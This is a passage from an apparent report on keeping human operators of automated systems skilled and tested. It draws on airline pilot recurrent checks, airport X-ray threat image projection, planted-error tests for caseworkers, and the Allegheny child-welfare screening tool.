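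The AI also has to actually be off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. Hospital staff may be more willing to work without it, since 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey reported by Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

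A deployer cannot judge from everyday results whether the practice is working. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they have learned. Competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person appear to reveal the difference. A deployer can look for it by testing operators without the system and recording those scores separately from their results with it. It is harder to say how often to repeat the test, because the colonoscopy studies disagree on whether skills decline at all, let alone how fast.

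## Airline pilots, who must train and be tested throughout their careers

Airline pilots spend much of each flight supervising automation, and regulators make them show at fixed intervals that they can still do the job. A pilot who fails cannot carry passengers until they pass. Yet licensed crews working under this system were flying in some of the best-known accidents of recent decades, including Air France 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The Air France pilots did not recognise what was happening to the aircraft. Boeing had not properly told the 737 MAX pilots about software that could push the nose down.

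### Licences, ratings and repeated tests

To fly an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating as well as a licence. A type rating is a qualification for one type of aircraft. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out the requirements in *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*. For an aircraft with more than one pilot, applicants take a course, a written exam of at least 100 multiple-choice questions and a practical test. If the cockpit has electronic displays, the syllabus covers the limits of the warning systems, how to recognise a computer fault, and how to fly when some of the computers have failed. A caseworker who uses an automated benefits system needs the same kind of knowledge about that system.

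The rating normally lasts a year. A pilot who lets it lapse has to be assessed, take any refresher training the assessors think necessary, and pass another test. EASA expects the training to be longer the more time has passed since the pilot last used the rating.

Airlines then have to keep testing their pilots. In a proficiency check, usually held in a simulator, pilots deal with emergencies such as an engine failure. In a line check, an examiner watches them on an ordinary flight. The table compares the intervals between checks in the US government's online code of regulations, the eCFR, with those in EASA's operating rules.

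| | US captains | Other US airline pilots | EU airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months | Every 24 months, or a simulator course based on a realistic flight | Twice a year |
| Further check or simulator course | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Yearly training as well as the checks |
| Line check | Every 12 months | Not required | Every 12 months |

The United Kingdom uses the same six-month and twelve-month intervals as the EU, according to the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, and kept them when it reworded its rules in October 2025. Under the UK CAA's guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, airlines should also cover all major system failures every three years.

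US pilots must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Those who miss this requirement have to make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Recurrent classroom training for jet pilots normally takes at least 24 hours and includes a quiz or other review of what they still know. By comparison, the Pakistani physicians who received wrong advice from a chatbot had taken a single 20-hour course.

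The examiner is usually a check pilot, whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved to judge other pilots' knowledge and skills (FAA, *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement*, 2024). If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give some extra training during the check and have the pilot try again. If the pilot still fails, the airline must stop using them until they pass a complete check. The training rules in the eCFR also require US airlines to identify pilots who fail repeatedly, give them remedial training and track their progress.

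European airlines can replace the traditional checks with evidence-based training, which uses exercises based on what goes wrong in real flights. Experts combine data from accident investigators, manufacturers and airlines, then rank the threats and errors for each generation of aircraft. Pilots attend at least two sessions a year and cover the full list of topics over three years. The method addresses the problem that pilots can become good at a fixed test without becoming better prepared for other failures.

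### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed readings stopped agreeing with each other, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers give less protection against dangerous inputs. The captain had already left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

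The aircraft could still fly, but the copilots' inputs made it stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew did not identify the stall, despite the aircraft's warnings. The aircraft fell from about 38,000 feet into the Atlantic in less than four minutes, killing all 228 people on board. The head of the French investigation said the pilots "had lost their understanding of the situation" (Karp, 2012, *Final AF 447 crash report reiterates speed sensor problems*).

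Airbus designs its automation to stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits. Kahn and colleagues note that this makes stalls uncommon, which raised concern after the crash that pilots were losing the skills to handle them, as Bainbridge had warned about plant operators. But the crew also received so many alerts at once that it was hard to tell what was happening. Training could have prepared them better for this, and a clearer display could also have helped.

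US airline pilots now have to practise for a similar emergency. Every 24 months they must fly a simulator by hand without reliable airspeed readings, recover from unusual positions and, with an instructor's guidance, recover from a full stall. The FAA adopted this rule in November 2013. The exercises closely match what the crew faced, but the accident cannot have started the rulemaking, because the docket number dates from 2008, the year before the crash.

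These exercises may teach recovery better than recognition. The Air France crew failed to recognize that their aircraft was stalling, but a pilot whose instructor has announced a stall exercise already knows. An airline could test recognition by introducing the airspeed fault without warning during a session on something else.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to keep the aircraft stable and help prevent stalls. It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings made it do so repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

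Pilots could fly the MAX without a new type rating because regulators treated it as a variant of the existing 737. Under European rules, pilots prepare for a variant through either familiarisation, which only requires additional knowledge, or differences training, which also includes practice on a training device or the aircraft. Pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX could take a short computer course without a simulator session, and neither the course nor the flight manual explained MCAS.

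US rules require airlines to train pilots on modifications to their aircraft, but an airline cannot teach a modification that the manufacturer has not explained. A benefits office would have the same problem if its software provider changed how the software counted income and left this out of the release notes. Testing caseworkers every six months would not prepare them for the change.

Boeing had also made assumptions about how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, and used them to judge how dangerous such a failure would be. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the two crashes and a third flight that narrowly avoided one. In a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, it found that on all three flights "the pilot responses differed and did not match the assumptions". Boeing could have learned this earlier by testing ordinary airline crews on the fault in a simulator,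 with all the accompanying alarms.

After the first crash, airlines received written warnings about the fault and the procedure for stopping it. The second crash happened about four months later. It is a reason to doubt that a written notice is enough when operators have only minutes to act, though it does not prove that simulator practice would have saved the aircraft.

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA also required pilots to complete new training, including time in a simulator, before flying the aircraft.

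Investigators did not say what percentage of the blame belonged to design in either case. The BEA, France's investigation bureau, states in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that its investigations aim solely to improve aviation safety. Kahn and colleagues attribute the Air France crash to a combination of human error and poor design, and the MAX crashes to complications from MCAS. The MAX crashes were therefore a training failure mainly because training was supposed to make up for a dangerous design. A second sensor could have prevented the fault, though better-prepared pilots might have survived it.

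### Which skills pilots lose

Researchers first measured how quickly pilots forget in a 1971 experiment. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

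Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation, so their skills might fade differently. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew with different amounts of automation, and a second pilot carried out their instructions without offering advice.

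The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, even though only two of them practised at least sometimes without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. On approaches flown by hand, a few pilots strayed from the required path to the runway, but they noticed quickly and broke off the landing. However, when pilots abandoned an approach and climbed away, those who steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on missed 38% of their assigned speeds, compared with 6% for those without the flight director. Partial automation may be harder to manage than flying by hand or leaving everything to the autopilot.

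Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally follows the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb with no significant errors. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. The pilots still knew how to operate the older equipment, but they made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

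Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Compass heading was skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
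| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many either didn't check further or kept following the faulty instrument. A caseworker who found a refusal odd but approved it without opening the payslips would be making the same mistake. A course that only taught people to notice problems would have done little to help these pilots.

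The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. When the stall warning first went off, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only 5 added power. Half had no more than 2 warnings during the exercise, while the rest had between 4 and 13. This suggests that the Air France crew faced a problem many experienced pilots would find difficult, though it does not mean that half would have crashed.

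Seven of the 16 pilots said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes during recurrent airline training. They did no better on any of the faults than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, and the Berlin students' practice did not carry over to other kinds of failure either. But comparing seven pilots with nine could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the pilots reported their training from memory.

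Pilots' thoughts while the automation was on may also matter. When asked roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when flying by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills. But weaker or less motivated pilots may both daydream more and make more mistakes, in which case telling them to concentrate would achieve less.

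The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how much any pilot's skills had declined. It also took place before the FAA's 2013 rule could have had much effect on training. Repeating it with pilots who have regularly practised flying without reliable airspeed would show whether the newer exercises help, and whether any benefit extends to faults the pilots have not practised.

### What offices and hospitals could copy

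Flying has become much safer. EASA gives average rates of 3.0 fatal accidents per million flights for the first generation of jets and 0.1 for the latest, which dates from 1988. These figures cannot separate the effect of recurrent training from that of the better engines, instruments and automation in newer aircraft. The intervals also differ between the United States and Europe, which is a reason not to treat six months as a scientifically established limit. The research supports practising thinking skills more often than manual ones, but it does not provide an exact timetable for deployers.

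The type rating would be fairly easy to copy. A hospital could require radiologists to pass a test on its particular image-reading system before they use it with patients, and again each year. A general certificate in AI would not count, just as a pilot's licence does not qualify the holder to fly every aircraft.

The consequence of failure gives the test much of its value, but it is harder to copy. A benefits office would have to stop a caseworker who failed from reviewing the system's decisions, and have enough trained staff to cover the work. An office that already allows only two minutes per file will be tempted to let everyone pass. In aviation, a regulator limits this temptation by approving the examiners and setting the manoeuvres, a check that is missing when an office writes and marks its own test.

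Office systems also change more often than aircraft. A pilot can expect two aircraft of the same type to behave in much the same way, while a provider may update an ADM system many times a year. Retraining everyone after each update would be impractical, but the distinction between familiarisation and differences training offers a compromise. Staff could read a note when an update changes the layout of the screen, but practise on sample files when it changes which cases the system gets wrong. The deployer or somebody independent should decide which training an update needs, because the provider has an interest in describing its update as minor.

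Without such a rule, updates tend to arrive as they do in cars. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers often receive new driver-assistance software over the air, with written notes and no test. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because their controls might not prevent drivers from misusing the automatic steering. The remedy was another software update, which came with a summary that drivers were not required to read.

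Aviation's simulators are expensive, but a caseworker's simulator can be little more than a computer with old case files on it. Establishing the right answers is harder. An examiner can see that a pilot is 300 feet too low, but two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether an applicant's hardship justifies an exception. Without reliable answers, a regular test measures only whether staff agree with the examiner. Hospitals can judge staff more reliably when later tests reveal whether a patient had cancer, though some missed cancers are never discovered.

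Incident reporting is also easier when many organisations use identical equipment. Airlines and investigators can combine reports of failures in the same type of aircraft and turn them into training exercises. Hospitals that use the same version of a diagnostic system could do this too, but a welfare agency with custom-built software may have only its own mistakes to learn from. It will not hear about many of those unless applicants appeal.

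Operators of ADM systems mostly need to keep track of a case, notice conflicts and work out their causes, which are the skills that faded in the flying experiments. This could justify testing them at least as often as pilots. But a caseworker who really reads each file practises these skills every day, unlike a pilot who leaves navigation to a computer. A deployer could start with a test every six months and lengthen the interval if scores don't fall.

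A line check could help here, because it shows how people work under ordinary conditions. UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* adds that airlines can use it to judge how useful their training is. A supervisor could similarly sit with a caseworker for an afternoon and see whether the caseworker opens the evidence before accepting a recommendation. But if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, 40 ordinary files will contain only about two errors, too few to judge how well the caseworker catches them. The office would also need to use a test with more errors or plant errors in everyday work, as airports do with X-ray images.

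## Airport X-ray screeners, who are tested with planted images while they work

Airport screeners check X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags to search. Almost no bag contains a bomb or a gun, so a screener could be bad at spotting them for years without anybody noticing. Many airports therefore insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and record whether the screener reacts, a method called threat image projection (TIP). Planted images give an airport hundreds of chances to see what each screener catches, whereas an examiner who watches an airline pilot on one ordinary flight may see nothing go wrong.

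### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport that used the method at its security checkpoints. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images each, showing bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items from several angles. The process had five steps:

1. The software added an item from the library to 2.9% of bags, or about one in 34, at a random position in the image.
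2. The screener inspected the image and pressed a button if they suspected a prohibited item.
3. The screen showed at once whether the item was a planted one. Screeners who do not react in time also get a message about the miss, according to Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.
4. If the item was planted, it disappeared and the screener examined the real bag again. If it was not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.
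5. The software logged a hit or a miss under the screener's name.

The fourth step protects passengers because nobody's bag is searched because of a planted image, and a planted gun cannot permanently distract the screener from a real one.

Some systems show complete pre-recorded bags instead. Staff can then remove unrealistic images in advance and plant harmless bags to measure how often a screener raises a false alarm. The airport's software could not measure false alarms this way. It only counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, often for liquids rather than suspected weapons. A screener there could therefore get a high score by being good at telling threats from harmless items or just by being quicker to suspect any bag.

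### Why people miss rare targets

People are less likely to find something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This is largely because they become less ready to respond. After hundreds of harmless bags, a screener wants stronger evidence before pressing the button. Planted images counteract this by making weapons less rare, and the messages tell screeners about misses they would otherwise never hear of. But the scores measure how well screeners do when they see a weapon in one bag out of 34. The same screeners might do worse if the airport switched the system off.

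Attention also fades during screening. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre for security screening, reports that performance on such tasks often falls within 30 minutes. In one study of airport screeners, it fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes, whereas a caseworker may review files all day.

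### Certificates and training hours

The table lists the EU's requirements for people who operate X-ray equipment. It combines *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* with the changes in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920*, whose rules on certification took effect in January 2026.

| Stage | What the screener must do |
|---|---|
| First certificate | Pass a theory test or interview, a practical test and a standardised test of reading X-ray images |
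| New certificate, at least every 3 years | Repeat the theory and image tests, and either take a practical test or have their performance at work evaluated |
| Every 6 months | Spend at least 6 hours on image training and testing, or train with planted images on the job |
| End of every 6 months | Receive an evaluation, which must guide later training |

Screeners who do not renew the certificate in time, normally within three months, lose their authorisation. An organisation that certifies screeners for the national authority must be independent of their employers and trainers, although approved instructors may run the practical test.

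Planted images can replace the six hours only if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different items and the screener spends at least a third of their working time on that equipment. The libraries in Buser and colleagues' study were far too small to qualify.

Training does seem to improve detection, and Buser and colleagues cite several studies as evidence. In one, screeners practised on a computer for about 20 minutes a week, and researchers tested them at the start, after three months and after six. They practised for a total of nearly nine hours in six months, well above the EU minimum. CASRA says that training works best when it adapts to each person and draws on a large, representative set of images. CASRA is not neutral, though, because it also develops tests for screeners and two of Buser's co-authors work there.

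Scores can also rise for reasons other than training. At the airport, the average share of planted items that screeners caught rose over four years to about 90%. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screeners and how much from screeners recognising pictures they had seen before, since the airport only had to replace a tenth of the pictures each year. A deployer that tests its staff before and after a course needs new cases for the second test.

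### What a score says about a screener

The study covered 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. Its main question was how many images an airport needs before a score is reliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for an individual.

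A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 1.7 times as many, or 159. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer.

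Most screeners now caught nearly everything, so there was little real difference between them, but their scores were no less accurate than before. A screener who catches 90% of 324 images has a true catch rate of roughly 86% to 93%. That estimate is precise enough for deciding whether the screener needs more training, but it is a poor basis for ranking colleagues who all score about 90%. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their results.

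The airport also ran covert tests to check whether scores on planted images reflected skill at finding real prohibited items. Auditors tried to smuggle such items through the checkpoint, and in nearly 1,200 tests, screeners found 79% of them. Screeners with better scores on planted images found more, and one who was a standard deviation above the average would find about 85%.

This result is useful, though an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found such a link in one data set but not in another. Buser and colleagues also used scores from both before and after each covert test, so their result is better evidence that scores and test results are correlated than that scores predict test results. Screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of smuggled ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

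### Planting wrong outputs among real files

A benefits office could use the same method by planting wrong recommendations among the files that caseworkers review. It would start with closed cases whose correct outcome is undisputed, perhaps because two senior caseworkers reached it independently. It would change the names and replace the system's recommendation with a wrong one, copying mistakes the system has made, such as counting wages twice. It would put these files in the normal queue along with an equal number of old files with correct recommendations. Caseworkers would decide them like any others, then find out which were tests and what they had missed.

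The evidence from airports does not guarantee that planted files would work with caseworkers. The X-ray machines in the study had no automatic detection of explosives, so the screeners were looking for weapons themselves and not checking a machine's recommendation. Planted files would show whether caseworkers follow wrong recommendations in those files, but nobody has shown that this predicts what they do with real ones.

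The greatest danger is that a planted mistake affects a real person. Closed files are safer than live ones with an altered recommendation, because an applicant could lose a benefit if the software failed to restore the original. The office should also block letters and payments from every test file. The EU takes a similar precaution with dogs that sniff out explosives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) requires handlers to train them on items that staff have already screened and secured.

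Feedback can also mislead screeners. If they have only ever seen planted weapons, they may assume a bag is harmless when the screen shows that the suspicious item was not a test. Similarly, a caseworker could question a refusal, learn that the file is real and drop the objection. The office should therefore reveal a test only after the caseworker has made a decision, and say nothing about the other files.

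Staff can also learn to recognise the tests. In an earlier study, screeners thought that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. Caseworkers would soon notice planted applications with old payslips or addresses that do not exist.

Caseworkers may also feel watched. Polish job-centre counsellors were reluctant to change a score when they knew the software recorded the change. Planted errors could instead lead people to override too much, because a caseworker whose bonus depends on catching them has a reason to override every doubtful result. The correct files in the test guard against this, and rechecking every real override would too. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the untrained operator overrides fewer than 60, which a colleague could recheck in a few days. Announcing the tests beforehand and using the first results only for training would also help.

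### What ten planted errors can show

Suppose a caseworker catches all ten planted errors. Someone who normally catches 74% of errors has about a 5% chance of doing this (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score therefore makes a catch rate below 74% unlikely, but the caseworker could still be missing a quarter of all errors.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to work out how often an AI could pass a test question by itself. The table converts the paper's figures into catch rates for an operator.

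| Planted errors | Missed | Lowest plausible catch rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 55% |
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 86% |
| 20 | 1 | 78% |
| 50 | 0 | 94% |

Showing that somebody catches more than 90% of errors takes 29 planted errors without a miss. For 95% it takes 59.

If a caseworker reviews 40 files a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, it takes two and a half weeks to test them on ten errors and about half a year to test them on 100. Even then, a caseworker who catches 80 out of 100 could have a true detection rate from 71% to 87%.

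An office can judge a whole team much sooner. Twenty caseworkers with ten planted errors each provide 200 results, and if they catch 160, the team's rate is probably between 74% and 85%. The files have to differ, because if all twenty people miss the same difficult file, the misses reflect the file's difficulty more than the team's skill.

### Why a quiz is a poor substitute

Questionnaires and quizzes are much cheaper. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do. Most such scales ask people to rate themselves, so they measure how skilled people think they are.

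Knowledge tests have problems too. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, taught AI to two groups of 13 trainees on a US Navy robotics programme. The course covered topics such as data quality, bias and what to do when an AI system fails. Trainees scored significantly higher on short quizzes after each unit than before it, but their scores on a general AI literacy test did not rise significantly.

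One explanation is that the general test was bad. The first version included questions about which research fields belong to AI, and treated understanding irony as something only humans do well. Bogart and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions for the second group, but scores still did not rise significantly. Scores on questions about handling data fell, perhaps because the course had trainees practise this without teaching them the terms. The quizzes may also have overstated how much trainees learned, since they answered the same questions before and after each unit.

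The second group then competed on tasks based on the jobs they were training for. One task was a set of multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one question, an AI system predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". Trainees had to work out how this would affect the system. The table shows how closely each test matched results on three practical tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none.

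| Practical task | General AI literacy test | Questions about realistic situations |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices and the use of AI | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Selecting and labelling images to train an AI model | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collecting and organising a set of images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The realistic questions did better on two of the three tasks. But these figures come from only ten people, and with so few, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Trainees answered the realistic questions only once, after the course, so nobody knows whether training raises those scores. None of the three tasks required them to catch an AI system's mistake in the middle of a job, as an operator must.

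### Tests made of real work

Peh and colleagues propose testing people on samples of real work, with a live AI on the screen. In one exercise, the AI writes a draft, and a program then inserts errors by adding a claim the source does not support or removing something important. The draft also contains true statements that look surprising. Candidates pass only if they correct the errors and leave the true statements alone, so they cannot pass by accepting the whole draft or by changing everything that looks suspicious.

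They suggest calculating sensitivity from both results. The usual formula gives an infinite value for a candidate who catches everything. To avoid this, they add half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so ten out of ten counts as 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

A bigger difficulty is that a candidate could pass by pasting the faulty draft and its source into the AI, and the score would then measure the AI's ability. When Peh and colleagues gave both to a current model, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. They therefore try each question on the AI alone before using it, and in some exercises they switch the AI off afterwards and ask candidates to explain what they submitted. An office should also find out which errors a second program can catch before it trains people to look for them.

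So far, the evidence for this test comes from simulated candidates. Only one of 155 answers copied straight from the AI reached the passing standard. The simulated bad candidates were less informative, because the AI playing them kept doing careful work. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. They acknowledge that somebody still has to compare its scores with supervisors' judgments of real work. A deployer could make a similar comparison by giving new caseworkers a work sample before they start and checking whether those who do well on it catch more planted errors later.

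## A course for child-welfare workers, and what a curriculum should contain

A course for child-welfare workers first has to settle what a good decision is. An airport can test its screeners because it knows which bags contain a planted weapon, but when a worker decides whether to send an investigator to a family, nobody yet knows what will happen to the child. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Toyota Research Institute studied this problem using the case of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child-abuse hotline have worked with an automated risk score since 2016.

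### The tool and the decision

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report of abuse or neglect. The tool's developers started from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). They could choose from 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier reports about the same people. The software converts the probability into a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 20.

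The score helps staff make one decision, whether to investigate a report. When a teacher or a relative calls the hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the household in the county's records and runs the tool. The screener recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. Regulations require an investigation in some cases, including alleged bodily injury and sexual abuse, so staff use their discretion mainly on other reports.

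Screeners sometimes see a label instead of a numerical score. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows only the words "high-risk protocol", and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and preselects no investigation. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it can't influence what they report.

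On an undated DHS web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County presents the tool as part of its current work. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have adopted similar tools.

### What workers did with wrong scores

Unlike the Polish job-centre counsellors, who rarely overrode their software, Allegheny's hotline staff rejected about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations. A software fault let researchers check whether the staff had rejected the right ones.

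After the launch, some database queries returned zero even though the records contained data, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct score for each report and compared it with the displayed score and the decision that followed. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were more than 12 points too low.

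At that time, a score of at least 18 for the risk of removal made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still approve screening the report out. Staff screened in 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake. The first figure includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled reports is somewhat wider.

Staff did better when the fault made a family look safer than it should have. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

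The workers' sensitivity (d′) was roughly 0.8 for understated scores and at least 0.2 for mistaken "mandatory" labels, so they were much better at catching risk that the tool had understated than risk it had overstated. "Wrong" here means only that the output differed from what the model would have calculated with complete data. Even with complete data, the model's estimate of the child's risk could have been inaccurate.

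The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A screener who mostly ignored the score and judged from the call and the records would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score came from those records too. But the workers did not ignore the score entirely. After the launch, they still screened in around 45% of all reports, while the share they screened in among reports that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%.

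De-Arteaga and her co-authors think it helped that staff could still open the original records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later operators of automated plants. Cheng and Chouldechova, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior hotline workers were far more likely to screen in a report even after accounting for the score, though that alone doesn't show that their decisions were better.

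### What they knew about the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The scoring tool had been in use for about five years, but the staff did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see how the score changed, and one asked a visiting researcher to explain it. Others formed their own theories about how it worked, some of which were wrong.

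According to the county's summary of this study, staff had been trained on the tool, so having a course was evidently not enough. Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, and more knowledge would not have removed either obstacle.

The staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the model predicted whether a court would order the child's removal within two years. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022), the designers meant the two assessments to complement each other, but workers were unsure how to combine them. Removal is also only a proxy for harm, because it depends on what investigators and judges do as well as on what happens at home.

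Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and to particular risk factors, and lacked context. They seldom changed their decisions to match the score, although they did not object to algorithms in principle.

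The model lacks context in every case, so a worker can use this explanation to defend either a sound objection or a first impression. Training has to help people tell the two apart.

### Training for "critical use"

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) defines critical use as the ability to weigh an AI prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. This is a standard for how an operator reaches a decision. The more common method compares each decision with a known correct answer, which works for a fault in a simulated spacecraft but works badly when the recorded outcome is not quite what the operator is trying to achieve.

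Suppose the tool gives a family a score of 17 because of two earlier reports and a parent's criminal record. The caller, a school nurse, mentions that the child's grandmother moved in last month and now cares for the child every day. No county database contains this, and it might be a good reason to worry less than the score suggests. If the nurse instead says that the family "has been in trouble before", the screener learns nothing new, because the score already reflects that history.

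The team's 2022 paper sketched two exercises. In the first, trainees decide real past cases with the tool's score on the screen and get immediate feedback. In the second, they guess the score before seeing it. Guessing would teach them what tends to raise or lower a score, which the Allegheny staff had tried to discover by rerunning the tool, but it would not teach them when to depart from the score.

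Practice on past cases is closer to the job, but it is hard to decide what feedback to give. Kawakami and colleagues point out that trainees who score points for predicting removals learn to imitate the model. Records of later outcomes are also incomplete for families the county never visited. The team therefore wanted to start with the abilities workers need, agree with the workers on how to measure them, and only then design the exercises.

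The 2023 study was a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening. It gave novices a fast, low-stakes way to practise making decisions with an AI prediction. After practising, they disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations suggest that they used the story of the case, which was not among the model's inputs, to decide when to rely on the prediction.

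This is encouraging because the practice changed when people disagreed with the AI. But the value of resembling experienced workers depends on how good their judgment is. Allegheny's staff coped fairly well with faulty scores, which is a reason to copy them, but they were weaker at catching overstated risk, and the senior ones screened in many more families. A novice trained to match them might also pick up those habits.

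The explanations are weaker evidence than the decisions, because people can give a sensible reason for a choice they made on other grounds. The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts show how easily people find a reason. An online exercise also does not reproduce a hotline, where a wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

A trainer could test critical use more directly with pairs of cases that have the same score and nearly the same story. In one case, the caller would add an important fact that is missing from the county's records. In the other, the caller would add a fact that the tool has already counted. A trainee who has learned critical use should change their assessment in the first case and keep it the same in the second. The trainer needs only a list of the data that the tool receives, not a record of what later happened to the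 child.

### What two regulators recommend

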